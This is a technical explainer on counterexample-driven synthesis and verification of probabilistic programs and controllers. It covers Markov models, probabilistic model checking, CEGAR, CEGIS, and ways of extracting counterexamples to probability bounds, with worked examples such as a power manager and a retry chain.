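# Counterexample-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs and Controllers

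## The design task and the models behind it

Counterexample-driven synthesis automatically constructs randomised programs and controllers. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a list of open design choices, and a set of requirements, such as a failure probability of at most 0.01. A search procedure selects an option for each open choice and computes whether the resulting design meets the requirements. If it does not, the procedure identifies which choices were enough to cause the violation. Any other design that makes those choices must also violate the requirements, so the search can discard all such designs without checking them. The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that establishes properties of a system by calculation on a mathematical model rather than by testing, which only samples the system's behaviour.

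### A power manager with open choices

Power management is a typical synthesis task. A device serves requests that arrive at random times and wait in a queue of limited capacity. Requests that arrive when the queue is full are lost. The device uses less energy when asleep, but it can't serve requests in that state and takes a random amount of time to wake. A power manager monitors the queue and sets the device's operating mode. *Dynamic Power Management*, a case study from the makers of the verification tool PRISM, models an IBM disk drive with five modes, only one of which allows it to read and write data.

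Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty*, treat a version with three modes: sleep, idle and active. Only the active mode serves requests, and even there an attempt occasionally fails. In each step the whole system shuts down with probability 0.001, which leaves 648.5 requests to process on average. Over that lifetime the power manager has to keep energy use as low as possible while the expected number of lost requests stays at or below one. It cannot see the exact queue length, only which of four fill levels the queue is in, and the boundary between the two middle levels is at half the capacity. The main control flow of the manager already exists. Seven details remain open:

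| Open choice | Options | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Queue capacity | 1 to 10 requests | 6 |
| Boundary between the two lower fill levels | 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of capacity | 10% |
| Boundary between the two upper fill levels | 60, 70, 80 or 90% of capacity | 90% |
| Mode at the lowest fill level | sleep, idle, active | idle |
| Mode at each of the other three levels | sleep, idle, active | active |

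These options give 10 × 5 × 4 × 3⁴ = 16,200 possible power managers. With their synthesis tool PAYNT, Andriushchenko and colleagues found the best one in about three minutes on a single processor core. It loses 0.617 requests on average, roughly one in a thousand. Its queue holds six requests, and 10% of that is less than one request, so the lowest fill level means an empty queue. The device idles when the queue is empty, works otherwise, and never sleeps, presumably because it would lose too many requests while waking up. A cautious manager with the largest queue and a permanently active device would use about 7% more power.

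### Markov chains, decisions and observations

Once each open choice has a value, the manager, the queue and the device together form a Markov chain, a set of states in which each state fixes the probabilities of the next state. A state records whatever matters for the future, such as the number of waiting requests and the current mode. The chains in the power-manager study have about 230 states on average. Formally, a Markov chain is a triple (S, s₀, P), where S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and the function P gives the probability P(s, t) of moving from state s to state t. The probabilities out of each state add up to one.

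A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action in each state, and the chosen action fixes the probabilities of the next state. If the power manager could set the mode in every state, with full knowledge of the queue, the model would be an MDP with the modes as actions. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the states and actions so far. The simplest policies are memoryless, which means they depend only on the current state. Since a policy settles every choice, an MDP with a memoryless policy is a Markov chain.

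The designer does not always control the choices in an MDP. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a randomised consensus protocol in which several processes update a shared counter and nobody controls the order of their turns. The choices in the MDP then determine which process goes next, and the protocol is correct only if it meets its requirement under every policy.

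The actual power manager has less information than an MDP policy because it sees a fill level, not the queue length. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) captures this by attaching an observation to every state. The policy chooses actions using only the observations and its own earlier actions, so two states with the same observation get the same action unless the histories before them differ. The effect of the missing information depends on the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from some trees before a raven reaches the orchard. In a variant where another player removes fruit at random before the start, the best policy wins with probability 0.666 if it sees the trees and 0.660 if it does not. The difference is small, but the POMDP computation took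 significantly longer, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given bound.

In this literature, a "probabilistic program" is a randomised system written as code. Its meaning is a Markov chain or an MDP, which is checked against a requirement. It may have finitely many states, like the power manager, or infinitely many, as when a loop increments a counter without limit. In Bayesian statistics and data modelling, the same term means a program that describes how a data set could have arisen, and synthesis fits the program to the data. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026), for example, fills a program's holes to make the observations as likely as possible. A power manager has no data set to fit, so it is judged only on whether it meets its requirements.

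### Requirements and how a tool checks them

A requirement puts a threshold on a probability or an expected cost. "The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01" is an upper-bound requirement, and "the probability of finishing within 20 steps is at least 0.9" is a lower-bound requirement. Much of the literature calls these safety and liveness properties, respectively. The notation P≤λ[◇T] means that the system eventually reaches a state in the target set T with probability at most λ. The limit on lost requests bounds an expected cost. Each lost request adds one to the cost, and the expected total may not exceed one.

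Probabilistic model checking decides whether a model meets such a bound. PRISM and Storm are two established tools for it, and both accept models in PRISM's language. They expand the program into its states and transition probabilities, then solve a system of equations. On request, they also return diagnostic information, such as the policy that achieves the best value.

Take a system that, from state s, fails with probability 0.2, returns to s for another try with probability 0.5, and ends safely with probability 0.3. Let x be the probability that it ever fails. Failure has happened already in the first case, the situation repeats itself in the second, and failure has become impossible in the third, so

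x = 0.2 · 1 + 0.5 · x + 0.3 · 0,

which gives 0.5x = 0.2 and x = 0.4. Adding up the attempts confirms it: 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … also comes to 0.4. The system meets the requirement "at most 0.5" and violates "at most 0.3", although no single attempt fails with a probability above 0.2.

Larger chains work in the same way, with one unknown per state. The unknown is 1 for a target state and 0 for a state from which no path leads to the target. For every other state s, the equation is x(s) = Σ P(s, t) · x(t), summing over all states t. The zeros have to be set explicitly because the safe end state loops back to itself forever, so its own equation would be x = x, which any number solves. Expected costs need only one extra term. If each attempt costs one unit, the expected cost n satisfies n = 1 + 0.5n, so the system makes two attempts on average.

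Suppose that s also offers a gentler action, which fails with probability 0.1, returns to s with probability 0.8 and ends safely with probability 0.1. This action halves the risk of each attempt, but a system that always uses it fails with probability 0.5 (the solution of x = 0.1 + 0.8x) because it makes many more attempts. For an MDP, the model checker therefore puts a minimum or a maximum over the actions into each equation, here x = min(0.2 + 0.5x, 0.1 + 0.8x). The solution is 0.4, which the original action achieves.

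Tools often approximate such solutions. Value iteration, a standard method, starts with x = 0 and repeatedly feeds the result back into the right-hand side. For the original chain, this produces 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4. A tool that stopped as soon as two successive values differed by less than 0.03 would return 0.375 and wrongly report that the chain meets a requirement of "at most 0.38". Storm's default precision is one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, they got a winning probability of 0.58 instead of 0.63 for the ordinary version of their board game. Hensel and colleagues write that Storm also offers exact rational arithmetic and techniques that keep value iteration from stopping too early.

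### Three forms of the synthesis task

Model checkers compute the best policy for an ordinary MDP efficiently, because picking the best action in a state requires only the values of its successor states. This approach does not work for the power manager, because its queue capacity is fixed for the whole run and its mode must be the same at every queue length within a fill level. A single decision therefore affects many states, and the best choice for one may be poor for another. Engineers also have other reasons to restrict policies. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) mentions policies that must fit into a small decision tree.

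The synthesis problem builds such restrictions into the set of designs. Let D be a finite set in which each design d assigns one option to every open choice, and let M(d) be the Markov chain that d produces. Engineers can write D down compactly as a sketch, a program whose open parts, the holes, each have a finite list of options. Given a list Φ of requirements, the task then takes one of three forms:

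- find any design d for which M(d) meets every requirement in Φ, or establish that D contains none;
- find, among the designs that meet Φ, one that minimises or maximises a further quantity;
- find a design that meets Φ and comes within a given percentage of the best value.

For the power manager, Φ contains the limit on lost requests, and the quantity to minimize is energy. Accepting a design that uses slightly more energy than the minimum can greatly reduce computing time. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a harder version with separate queues for urgent and ordinary requests and over 43 million designs. PAYNT took about 6.5 hours to cover all the designs and identify the best, which uses 30% less power than a permanently active device. It found a design within 0.2% of that optimum in only seven minutes.

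Parameter synthesis and robust synthesis are closely related to this problem. In parameter synthesis, the state graph is fixed and only the transition probabilities vary. Here, as *Syntax-Guided Synthesis in Probabilistic Programs* points out, the set of programs is finite and their control flow often differs. For example, a queue of capacity ten has states that a queue of capacity one lacks. In robust synthesis, a single policy has to reach the threshold in every one of a set of environments. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a beetle on a small grid of coloured tiles. The beetle must move in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles, and it must reach its target from each of three starting cells.

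### Why checking designs one by one fails

Since D is finite, a computer could in principle model-check every design, but k open choices with n options each give nᵏ designs. For the power manager with two queues, Andriushchenko and colleagues estimate that checking all 43 million designs one by one would take more than a month. Each check is quick, since a month divided by 43 million is about 0.06 seconds, but there are too many designs to check this way. Adding one more open choice with three options would triple the total time.

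The number of possible designs can grow quickly even when each addition looks small. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) shows this with Herman's protocol, which a ring of identical network stations uses to settle which of them holds a token. Each station compares its own bit with its neighbour's and, if the two match, sets its bit by a coin flip. If the only open choice is the coin's bias, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, there are nine designs. Adding one bit of memory per station, with a separate bias for each memory value and a rule for updating the memory, raises the number to 648. Letting the coin and the update also depend on the token bits raises it to 10,368, and the largest version in the paper has 3.1 million designs.

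Finding a design that meets a bound on a reachability probability is NP-complete in the number of open choices, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Heck and colleagues note that in the worst case a solver typically has to reason about every policy.

Practical instances are often easier because many designs are similar. In the best power manager with one queue, the boundary at 90% has no effect, since the device is active on both sides of it. Three other designs therefore behave identically, and a one-by-one search would check all four. Designs can also fail for the same reason. In the 2025 study, analysing one failed design with a queue capacity of one shows that this capacity alone breaks the limit on lost requests, even if the device is always active. That single check rules out all 1,620 designs with that capacity, out of 16,200 in total.

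## How counterexamples guide verification and synthesis without probabilities

The search procedures for probabilistic designs are based on two methods for circuits and programs without probabilities. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) verifies a given system on a simplified model and uses each false alarm to make the model more precise. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) searches for a program that meets a specification and uses each failed attempt to rule out others.

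### Checking a smaller model first

A typical requirement for a circuit is that no path leads from an initial state to an error state. The difficulty is the number of states, since a circuit with 500 one-bit memory cells can have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ of them. *Localization reduction*, a technique from 1994, already used counterexamples to decide which variables of a large system a smaller model should include, but it could only keep a variable whole or drop it. A more flexible loop appeared in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Three years later, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, gave the full theory. The loop has four steps:

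1. Merge the states into blocks, without mixing error states and other states in one block. Each block becomes a state of the abstract model. Block A has a transition to block B if at least one state in A has a transition to at least one state in B.
2. Model-check the abstract model. If no abstract path reaches an error block, the real system is correct and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, take the abstract path A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ that the model checker returns and replay it on the real system. S₁ contains the initial states in A₁, and each later set Sᵢ contains the states in Aᵢ that the system can reach in one step from Sᵢ₋₁. If Sₙ is not empty, the violation is real and the loop ends.
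4. If some Sᵢ is empty, the counterexample is spurious. Split the block before it, Aᵢ₋₁, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a system has states 0 to 4, where 0 is the initial state and 4 is the error, and its transitions are 0→1, 1→2, 2→2 and 3→4. The system can never reach 4, because no transition leads to 3. If the first abstraction merges 2 and 3, the block {2, 3} inherits the transition from 1 to 2 and the transition from 3 to 4, so the model checker returns the path 0, 1, {2, 3}, 4. Replaying this path on the original system produces the sets {0}, {1} and {2}, and then the empty set, because 2 leads only to itself. State 2 is called a "dead end" because the replay reaches it but cannot continue to 4, while state 3 has a transition to 4 but is never reached. Splitting the block into 2 and 3 gives a new model with no path from 0 to 4.

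A proof on the abstract model also holds for the real system, because replacing each state on a real path with its block always gives an abstract path. Step 1 ensures this by creating an abstract transition for every real one. If no abstract path reaches an error block, no real path can reach an error state. A violation in the abstract model may not exist in the real system, because an abstract path can enter a block through one state and leave it through another. Proofs transfer in this way only for requirements on all paths. If the requirement is that some path reaches a goal, the abstract model might contain such a path when the real system does not.

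Some violations are infinite paths. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow and must always turn red again. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into one block, "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. A replay can't follow an infinite path to its end, but three consecutive visits to "go" are enough here because the block has only two states. A real path that made all three visits would have to repeat a state, and the light could then repeat that stretch forever. In the replay, the light goes from green to yellow and then has to leave the block, so the violation is spurious. In general, it is enough to replay the loop n + 1 times, where n is the number of states in the loop's smallest block.

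### Where to split a block

The loop doesn't specify how to split a block. Besides dead ends and states that could continue, a block may contain irrelevant states, which the replay doesn't reach and which have no transition to the next block. These can go on either side of the split.

A coarse split is better because it keeps the model small. If individual states could be grouped freely, two parts would always be enough. For efficiency, however, Clarke and colleagues' tool stores the abstraction as a grouping of the values of each variable, or of each small cluster of variables. With two variables, the block is a grid with one variable's values as rows and the other's as columns. Two columns can stay together unless some row has a dead end in one column and a state that could continue in the other. In a three-by-three example from the paper, one valid grouping of rows and columns produces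 six blocks and another produces four.

Finding the coarsest split is NP-hard because of the irrelevant states. They fit with anything, so column A may be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C are incompatible. Choosing the best groups is then as hard as dividing a network into the fewest groups whose members are all directly linked to each other. Without irrelevant states, there is a single coarsest split, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The tool therefore treats irrelevant states as if they could continue, which always removes the false alarm but may create more blocks than necessary.

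Two equally coarse splits of a block can lead to different numbers of refinement rounds. Suppose the loop starts on the five-state system with only two blocks, {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4}. The first abstract path goes directly from the large block to 4. State 0 is the dead end, 3 could continue, and 1 and 2 are irrelevant. The tool's rule separates {0} from {1, 2, 3}. Two more false alarms follow, so the loop takes three rounds and ends with five blocks, as many as the system has states. If 1 and 2 stay with 0 instead, the blocks are {0, 1, 2}, {3} and {4}. No transition leaves {0, 1, 2}, so the proof is complete after one round.

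On a finite system, the loop always ends, because every split adds a block and there cannot be more blocks than states. But the method helps only if the loop ends well before reaching that limit. Clarke and colleagues tested this on a Fujitsu multimedia processor, after the company's engineers removed the parts that only carry data and reduced the design to about 500 one-bit memory cells. Two other model checkers failed on this reduced version. The CEGAR tool finished after three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

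### Predicates and device drivers

Software needs a different way of describing blocks because a program's variables and call stack can produce infinitely many states. The usual solution is predicate abstraction. A predicate is a statement about program variables, such as x < y, that is true or false in each state. Two states at the same program location belong to the same block if they agree on every chosen predicate. Clarke and colleagues build the first abstraction of a circuit in a similar way, using the conditions in its description. For example, if x and y each range from 0 to 2 and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine combinations of values form five blocks.

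Suppose a driver acquires a lock if n > 0, does some work that leaves n unchanged, and releases the lock if n > 0. It must not return while holding the lock. If the only predicate is "the driver holds the lock", the abstract program can acquire the lock and then skip the release. To replay this path, the tool translates it into a logical formula, which requires both n > 0 and n ≤ 0. A solver finds no values that satisfy the formula, so the path is spurious. Adding the predicate n > 0 removes it.

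The necessary predicate is not always in the program text, so many tools find it by interpolation, a technique from logic. The tool cuts the impossible path at some location and looks for a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second part, and mentions only variables that the two parts share. If the first part sets a = 5 and b = a + 1 and the second part requires b < 0, the statement can only be about b. Both b = 6 and b ≥ 0 qualify, but b ≥ 0 is more likely to exclude similar paths because b = 6 describes little more than this one.

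New predicates can also greatly enlarge the abstract program, since k predicates can distinguish up to 2ᵏ blocks at every program location. Lazy abstraction limits this growth. The tool explores the abstract program as a tree of paths and, after a false alarm, adds predicates only to the part of the tree where the replay failed, leaving coarser blocks in the other branches. Interpolation suits this approach because each interpolant belongs to a particular location on the path. *Software Model Checking* (Jhala and Majumdar, 2009) surveys this field.

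The best-known practical test was on device drivers. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that bugs in kernel-level drivers caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP, and that one source of these bugs was the complicated rules for calling Windows functions. Microsoft's SLAM project used CEGAR with predicate abstraction to check C drivers against such rules. For one class of drivers, 25.7% of the first version's alarms were false. By 2010, the second version's false alarm rate was under 4% for that class and under 0.05% for a newer one, and Microsoft could make the check compulsory for Windows 7 drivers. Microsoft Research reports that SLAM's creators, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani, won the Computer Aided Verification conference's 2011 award for demonstrating these techniques on real programs.

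Tools other than SLAM have also succeeded on drivers. BLAST, a tool from Berkeley, introduced lazy abstraction and checked Linux and Windows drivers. CPAchecker, a later tool, lets users combine several kinds of program analysis, including predicate abstraction with interpolation, and developers have used it on Linux drivers. Drivers suit the method because rules about locks and function calls often depend on only a few facts about the program's state. A verification result covers only the listed rules, not all bugs, and relies on a model of the operating system around the driver. If that model allows behaviour that the real operating system excludes, a counterexample that replays successfully can still be a false alarm.

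### When refinement never ends

On a program with infinitely many states, the loop may keep refining forever. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then repeatedly adds 2, and x = 7 is the error. The program is correct because x is always even. A loop that starts with the two blocks "x = 7" and "x ≠ 7" finds a false path, because 5 is in the second block and leads to 7. If the loop splits off the state that could continue, it creates blocks for 5, 3, 1, −1, .... If it splits off the dead end instead, it creates blocks for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, .... Each split removes the latest false path but allows another. The predicate "x is even" would complete the proof immediately, but excluding a single false path doesn't require such a general predicate.

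This failure shows up as a growing list of similar predicates and ever longer counterexamples. A better choice of predicates prevents it in many cases but not in all, because no algorithm can decide for every program with unbounded variables whether it can reach an error. With bounded variables the process must end, but it can take too long in practice. If x is a 32-bit integer that wraps around, either way of splitting needs about two billion rounds.

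### Proposing and checking programs

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) used counterexamples to write programs. The programmer supplies a specification, which is a simple and possibly slow program that computes the right result, and a sketch of a faster program with holes in place of the difficult constants. For example, to isolate the rightmost 0 in a binary word x, the programmer may suspect that the answer has the form "not (x + □) and (x + □)", where "not" and "and" act bit by bit. The synthesiser fills the holes with 0 and 1.

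If P(x) is the output of the specification on input x, and S(x, c) is the output of the sketch with the values c in its holes, the task is to find

a c such that P(x) = S(x, c) for every input x.

The words "for every" make this difficult, since even a small program can have billions of inputs. CEGIS replaces them with a short list of inputs that grows as needed. It uses two SAT solvers, programs that find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula or establish that none exist. One acts as the proposer and the other as the checker:

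1. Start the list with one random input.
2. The proposer looks for hole values that give the correct output on every input in the list. If there are none, no completion of the sketch is correct, and the loop ends.
3. The checker looks for any input on which the proposed program differs from the specification. If there is none, the program is correct, and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, add that input to the list and go back to step 2.

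Suppose the task is to find a number h from 0 to 7 such that h·x = x + x for every x from 0 to 7. The first input is x = 0, on which every h is correct, so the proposer picks h = 0. The checker returns the counterexample x = 1, where the program outputs 0 instead of 2. The next h must satisfy h·1 = 2, which leaves only h = 2, and the checker finds no error. This one counterexample eliminated seven of the eight candidates, although the checker examined only one of the seven.

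A different counterexample may eliminate fewer candidates. Suppose the program uses three-bit arithmetic, where results wrap around at 8, and the checker returns x = 2 as a counterexample to h = 0. Both h = 2 and h = 6 produce the correct output 4 on this input, since 6·2 = 12 wraps around to 4. If the proposer picks 6, the loop needs another counterexample to rule it out.

The loop always ends for programs with finitely many inputs, because each candidate is correct on every input in the list and so each counterexample must be new. In the worst case, the list grows to contain every input, but Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of iterations in their experiments grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits in the holes. Their largest test was one round of the AES encryption standard, which processes a 128-bit block. The sketch left 32,768 bits of lookup tables open.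 The loop filled them after 655 iterations, spending about 13 minutes proposing candidates and 66 checking them on 2006 hardware. The resulting cipher was less than 10% slower than a hand-optimised version.

The sketch greatly affects the running time. For a program that counts the ones in a 16-bit word, synthesis took 1,594 seconds when the sketch left the loop count, masks and shift distances open. The time fell to 22 seconds when the sketch stated only that the shift distance starts at one and that each iteration multiplies it by some number. Fixing the loop count instead reduced it only to 319 seconds. The checker guarantees correctness only for the input size it receives. For instance, it verified a synthesised multiplication algorithm for 12-bit numbers, but the programmer had to show that the algorithm works for longer ones.

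The 2006 paper calls its search "counterexample-driven". *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, uses the name CEGIS for a version that handles multithreaded programs. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama explains that the programmer provides the strategy and the synthesiser works out the low-level details.

### Which counterexamples help a learner

The "inductive" in CEGIS refers to generalising from examples, as machine learning does. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, place CEGIS in a family they call oracle-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes programs and sends queries to an oracle, usually a solver or a model checker. In standard CEGIS, the oracle supplies examples of correct behaviour and counterexamples to candidates. Other oracles can classify a behaviour as correct or incorrect, or return an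 input on which two remaining candidates differ. Such distinguishing inputs are useful when a full check against the specification would take too much computation, as in the analysis of deliberately obscured malware.

Machine learning theory normally takes the oracle as given, whereas the designer of a synthesis tool can choose it. Jha and Seshia therefore compare several kinds of counterexample:

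- any counterexample;
- the smallest one, in some fixed order such as the length of a run;
- one below a fixed size;
- one smaller than the largest correct example so far, which resembles the industrial practice of simulating a system only for as long as its known correct runs.

A size limit can hide errors. If all the mistakes of a wrong program lie above the limit, the checker finds nothing.

The comparison covers infinite sets of programs, where CEGIS may never end, and the criterion is whether the learner eventually settles on a correct program. With unlimited memory, a learner can learn exactly the same sets of programs from the smallest counterexamples as from arbitrary ones. It becomes strictly weaker if the size of the counterexamples is limited by the correct examples seen so far. With finite memory, smallest and arbitrary counterexamples are still equally powerful, but size-limited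 counterexamples let the learner learn some sets of programs that it cannot learn from the other two kinds, and vice versa. This is presumably because the size limit depends on all the earlier correct examples, so the oracle's answers contain information about examples that the learner has had to forget.

Despite these results, smallest counterexamples may still be useful in practice. In the three-bit example, x = 1 is the smallest counterexample to h = 0 and saves a round compared with x = 2. Jha and Seshia leave open how smallest counterexamples affect speed for infinite sets of programs. For finite sets, they prove a lower bound on the number of counterexamples, the "teaching dimension", which is the number of examples a teacher needs to single out any program in the set. Apart from lucky guesses, no CEGIS procedure can use fewer. For the multiplication task, the teaching dimension is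 one, because the correct output on x = 1 identifies h.

### One system or many candidates

CEGAR and CEGIS both repeat a cycle of checking and learning from failure. CEGAR keeps the system fixed and adds detail to a model of it until it finds a proof or a real violation. The main risk is that the model grows as large as the system or never stops growing. CEGIS keeps the specification fixed and rules out candidate programs until it finds a correct one or concludes that the sketch has none. Its main risk is that each failure eliminates too few candidates.

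A CEGAR counterexample comes from a simplified model, so the tool has to replay it on the original system to check that it is real. A CEGIS counterexample comes from the candidate program itself and needs no replay. It also rules out any other candidate that gives a wrong output on the same input. Probabilistic systems complicate both loops because a single path or input is often not enough to show that a failure probability is too high.

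## Extracting a counterexample to a probability bound

A requirement such as "failure probability at most 0.36" allows some failing runs, so a single failing run is not enough to refute it. The retry chain from the first section fails with probability 0.2 at each attempt, tries again with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends safely. Its total failure probability of 0.4 breaks the requirement, but its most likely failing run has a probability of only 0.2. A counterexample therefore has to include enough failing runs for their total probability to exceed 0.36.

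Such a counterexample can be a set of runs, a part of the state space or a part of the program text. Model checking returns only the number 0.4, which doesn't show where the probability comes from. Tools therefore compute the counterexample in a separate step after the model checker has found the violation, as Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*.

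### Sets of paths

Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define a counterexample to "at most λ" as a set of finite paths whose probabilities add up to more than λ. Each path starts in the initial state and stops at the first target state, so no path is the beginning of another and no run is counted twice. The failing paths of the retry chain have probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The first three add up to 0.35, and the fourth raises the total to 0.375, so a counterexample to "at most 0.36" needs four paths.

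To use as few paths as possible, the tool collects them in order of decreasing probability. Logarithms turn the product of a path's transition probabilities into a sum, so if a transition with probability P has length −ln P, the most probable path is the shortest one. In the retry chain, failing has length 1.61 and retrying has length 0.69, so the failing paths have lengths 1.61, 2.30, 3.00 and so on. Standard algorithms for the k shortest paths produce them one by one, and the tool stops when their total probability exceeds λ. If the requirement has a deadline of h steps, finding the most probable path takes time proportional to h times the number of transitions.

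The number of paths in a counterexample can become very large as the threshold approaches the true probability. The first n paths of the retry chain have a total probability of 0.4 · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ). A threshold of 0.399 therefore requires nine paths, and the requirement "below 0.4" has no finite counterexample, because every finite sum stays below 0.4. Han and colleagues prove that a violated bound of the form "at most λ" always has a finite counterexample, but it may be too large to use. For a protocol that elects a leader in a ring of computers, they found that the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially in parameters such as the number of processes. Damman also reports exponential growth in practice.

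Long lists of paths are also repetitive, since many entries differ only in how often they go round a loop. Han and colleagues compress them into regular expressions, which can describe "any number of retries, then failure" in one line. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) shows that the most probable paths can be misleading. In its example, a chain goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6, and both branches end in the target. The left branch leaves its loop quickly, so its probability is concentrated in a few paths, while the right branch stays in its loop longer and spreads its probability over many paths, each below 0.01. The six most probable paths all go left, but repairing only the left branch would still leave a failure probability of at least 0.6, above the permitted 0.5.

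They solve this by replacing each group of states that can all reach one another with direct transitions from its entrances to its exits. The resulting chain has no loops except at its end states, and each of its paths represents a family of original paths. The example has two families, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the right-hand one is a complete counterexample by itself, whereas a list of individual paths would need 26 entries.

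### Critical subsystems

A critical subsystem is a set of states whose behaviour alone breaks the bound. To test a set, a tool keeps the transitions among its states and to the target, and redirects all others to a sink, a harmless state that the system never leaves. If the failure probability of this smaller chain still exceeds λ, the set is critical. Some of the redirected runs may also fail in the original system, so the true failure probability is at least as high.

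In the retry chain, the state s alone forms a critical subsystem. Because the subsystem keeps the loop on s, it covers all of the infinitely many failing paths, whose total probability is 0.4. The same subsystem therefore refutes the bounds "at most 0.36", "at most 0.399" and "below 0.4".

Finding the smallest critical subsystem is an optimisation problem. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, solve a general version of it with mixed integer linear programming, which handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a Markov chain, the problem reduces to

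minimise Σ x(s), subject to
p(s₀) > λ,
p(s) ≤ x(s) and p(s) ≤ Σ P(s, t) · p(t) for every non-target state s,

where p is 1 in target states. The variable x(s) is 1 if the subsystem contains s and 0 otherwise. The number p(s) can be no higher than the probability of failing from s inside the subsystem, and omitting a state forces its p to zero. The tool first deletes all states that cannot reach the target, for the same reason that a model checker sets their values to zero.

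The number of states needed to violate the bound varies greatly between models. Seven are enough in one model of a wireless network with 96,419 states, whereas the smallest critical subsystem in a model of a wired network with 1,038 states has 540.

### Certificates that contain a subsystem

A related approach obtains the subsystem from a proof of the violation. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, base it on Farkas' lemma, a classical result about when linear inequalities have a solution. For a Markov chain that eventually either fails or ends safely, a certificate assigns a number z(s) ≥ 0 to each state that is not an end state. It has to satisfy z(s₀) > λ and, for every such state,

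z(s) ≤ P(s, fail) + Σ P(s, t) · z(t).

In the retry chain, z(s) = 0.38 is a certificate against the bound "at most 0.36" because it exceeds 0.36 and satisfies z(s) ≤ 0.2 + 0.5 · z(s), whose right-hand side is 0.39. Checking this doesn't require solving an equation. Applying the inequality to its own right-hand side n times shows that z(s) is at most the probability of failing within n steps plus a remainder for runs that are still going. The remainder shrinks to zero as n grows, so the probability of failing is at least 0.38, which violates the bound.

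The states with z(s) > 0 form a critical subsystem. A state with value zero contributes nothing to the right-hand side of any inequality, so removing it leaves the certificate valid. The smallest critical subsystem therefore corresponds to the certificate with the most zeros.

Another type of certificate assigns each state s a number y(s) that resembles its expected number of visits. Multiplying these numbers by the transition probabilities gives the arrivals at each state and the total failures, and the initial state gets one extra arrival. No y(s) may exceed the arrivals at s, and the failures must exceed λ. In the retry chain, y(s) = 1.9 works because the arrivals are 1 + 0.5 · 1.9 = 1.95 and the failures are 0.2 · 1.9 = 0.38.

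Jantsch, Harder and colleagues (2020), in *SWITSS*, turned this theory into a tool. SWITSS can search for the smallest subsystem exactly or look for a small one with a faster heuristic:

1. Find a certificate that minimises the sum of all its values.
2. Give each state a new weight of 1/z(s), or a very large weight if z(s) is zero.
3. Find a certificate that minimises the weighted sum, and repeat.

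States with small values get large weights in the next round's objective, which pushes their values towards zero. Each round needs only linear programming, without integer variables. In the 2020 experiments, five rounds took at most 3.5 seconds on a consensus protocol with 786 states and 513 seconds on a network protocol with 66,720 states. The exact search hit its 20-minute limit on both. On smaller instances where the exact search finished, the heuristic's subsystems were close to the smallest possible.

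The heuristic sometimes returned a larger subsystem after the threshold was lowered. That subsystem wasn't minimal, since the one for the higher threshold would still have been valid. Unlike non-minimality, rounding can affect validity. Solvers may return values that slightly violate an inequality, so the certificate checker in SWITSS accepts a tolerance. If the claimed probability exceeds the bound by no more than that tolerance, exact arithmetic is needed to determine whether the bound is actually exceeded.

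### Program commands

An engineer repairing a program may find even a small subsystem hard to read. PRISM programs consist of commands, each with a condition and a list of random outcomes, and a single command can generate thousands of transitions. Wimmer and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of commands that breaks the bound on its own. At least one command in this set has to change, because changes elsewhere cannot remove the violation.

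They demonstrated this on the consensus protocol from the first section, where each process flips a coin to decide whether to lower or raise the shared counter. They planted an error by giving the coin a bias of 0.8 towards the outcome that lowers the counter. The probability that all processes agree on that outcome rose from 0.5556 to 0.9999. For a bound of 0.5, the smallest critical set didn't include the command that raises the counter. The violation therefore occurs even if the counter never goes up, which suggests that the coin flip is at fault.

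The computation uses the same kind of integer program, with one yes-or-no variable per command instead of one per state. Wimmer and colleagues report these results, among others, with a limit of ten minutes per search:

| Model | States | Smallest subsystem found | Commands | Smallest command set found | Time for command set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 2 processes | 144 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 69 s |
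| Wired network access | 7,958 | 1,769 (not proved minimal) | 38 | 36 | 77 s |
| FireWire leader election | 17,190 | 412 (not proved minimal) | 68 | 28 | 391 s |
| Wireless network, 1 collision | 96,419 | 7 | 78 | 8 | 2 s |
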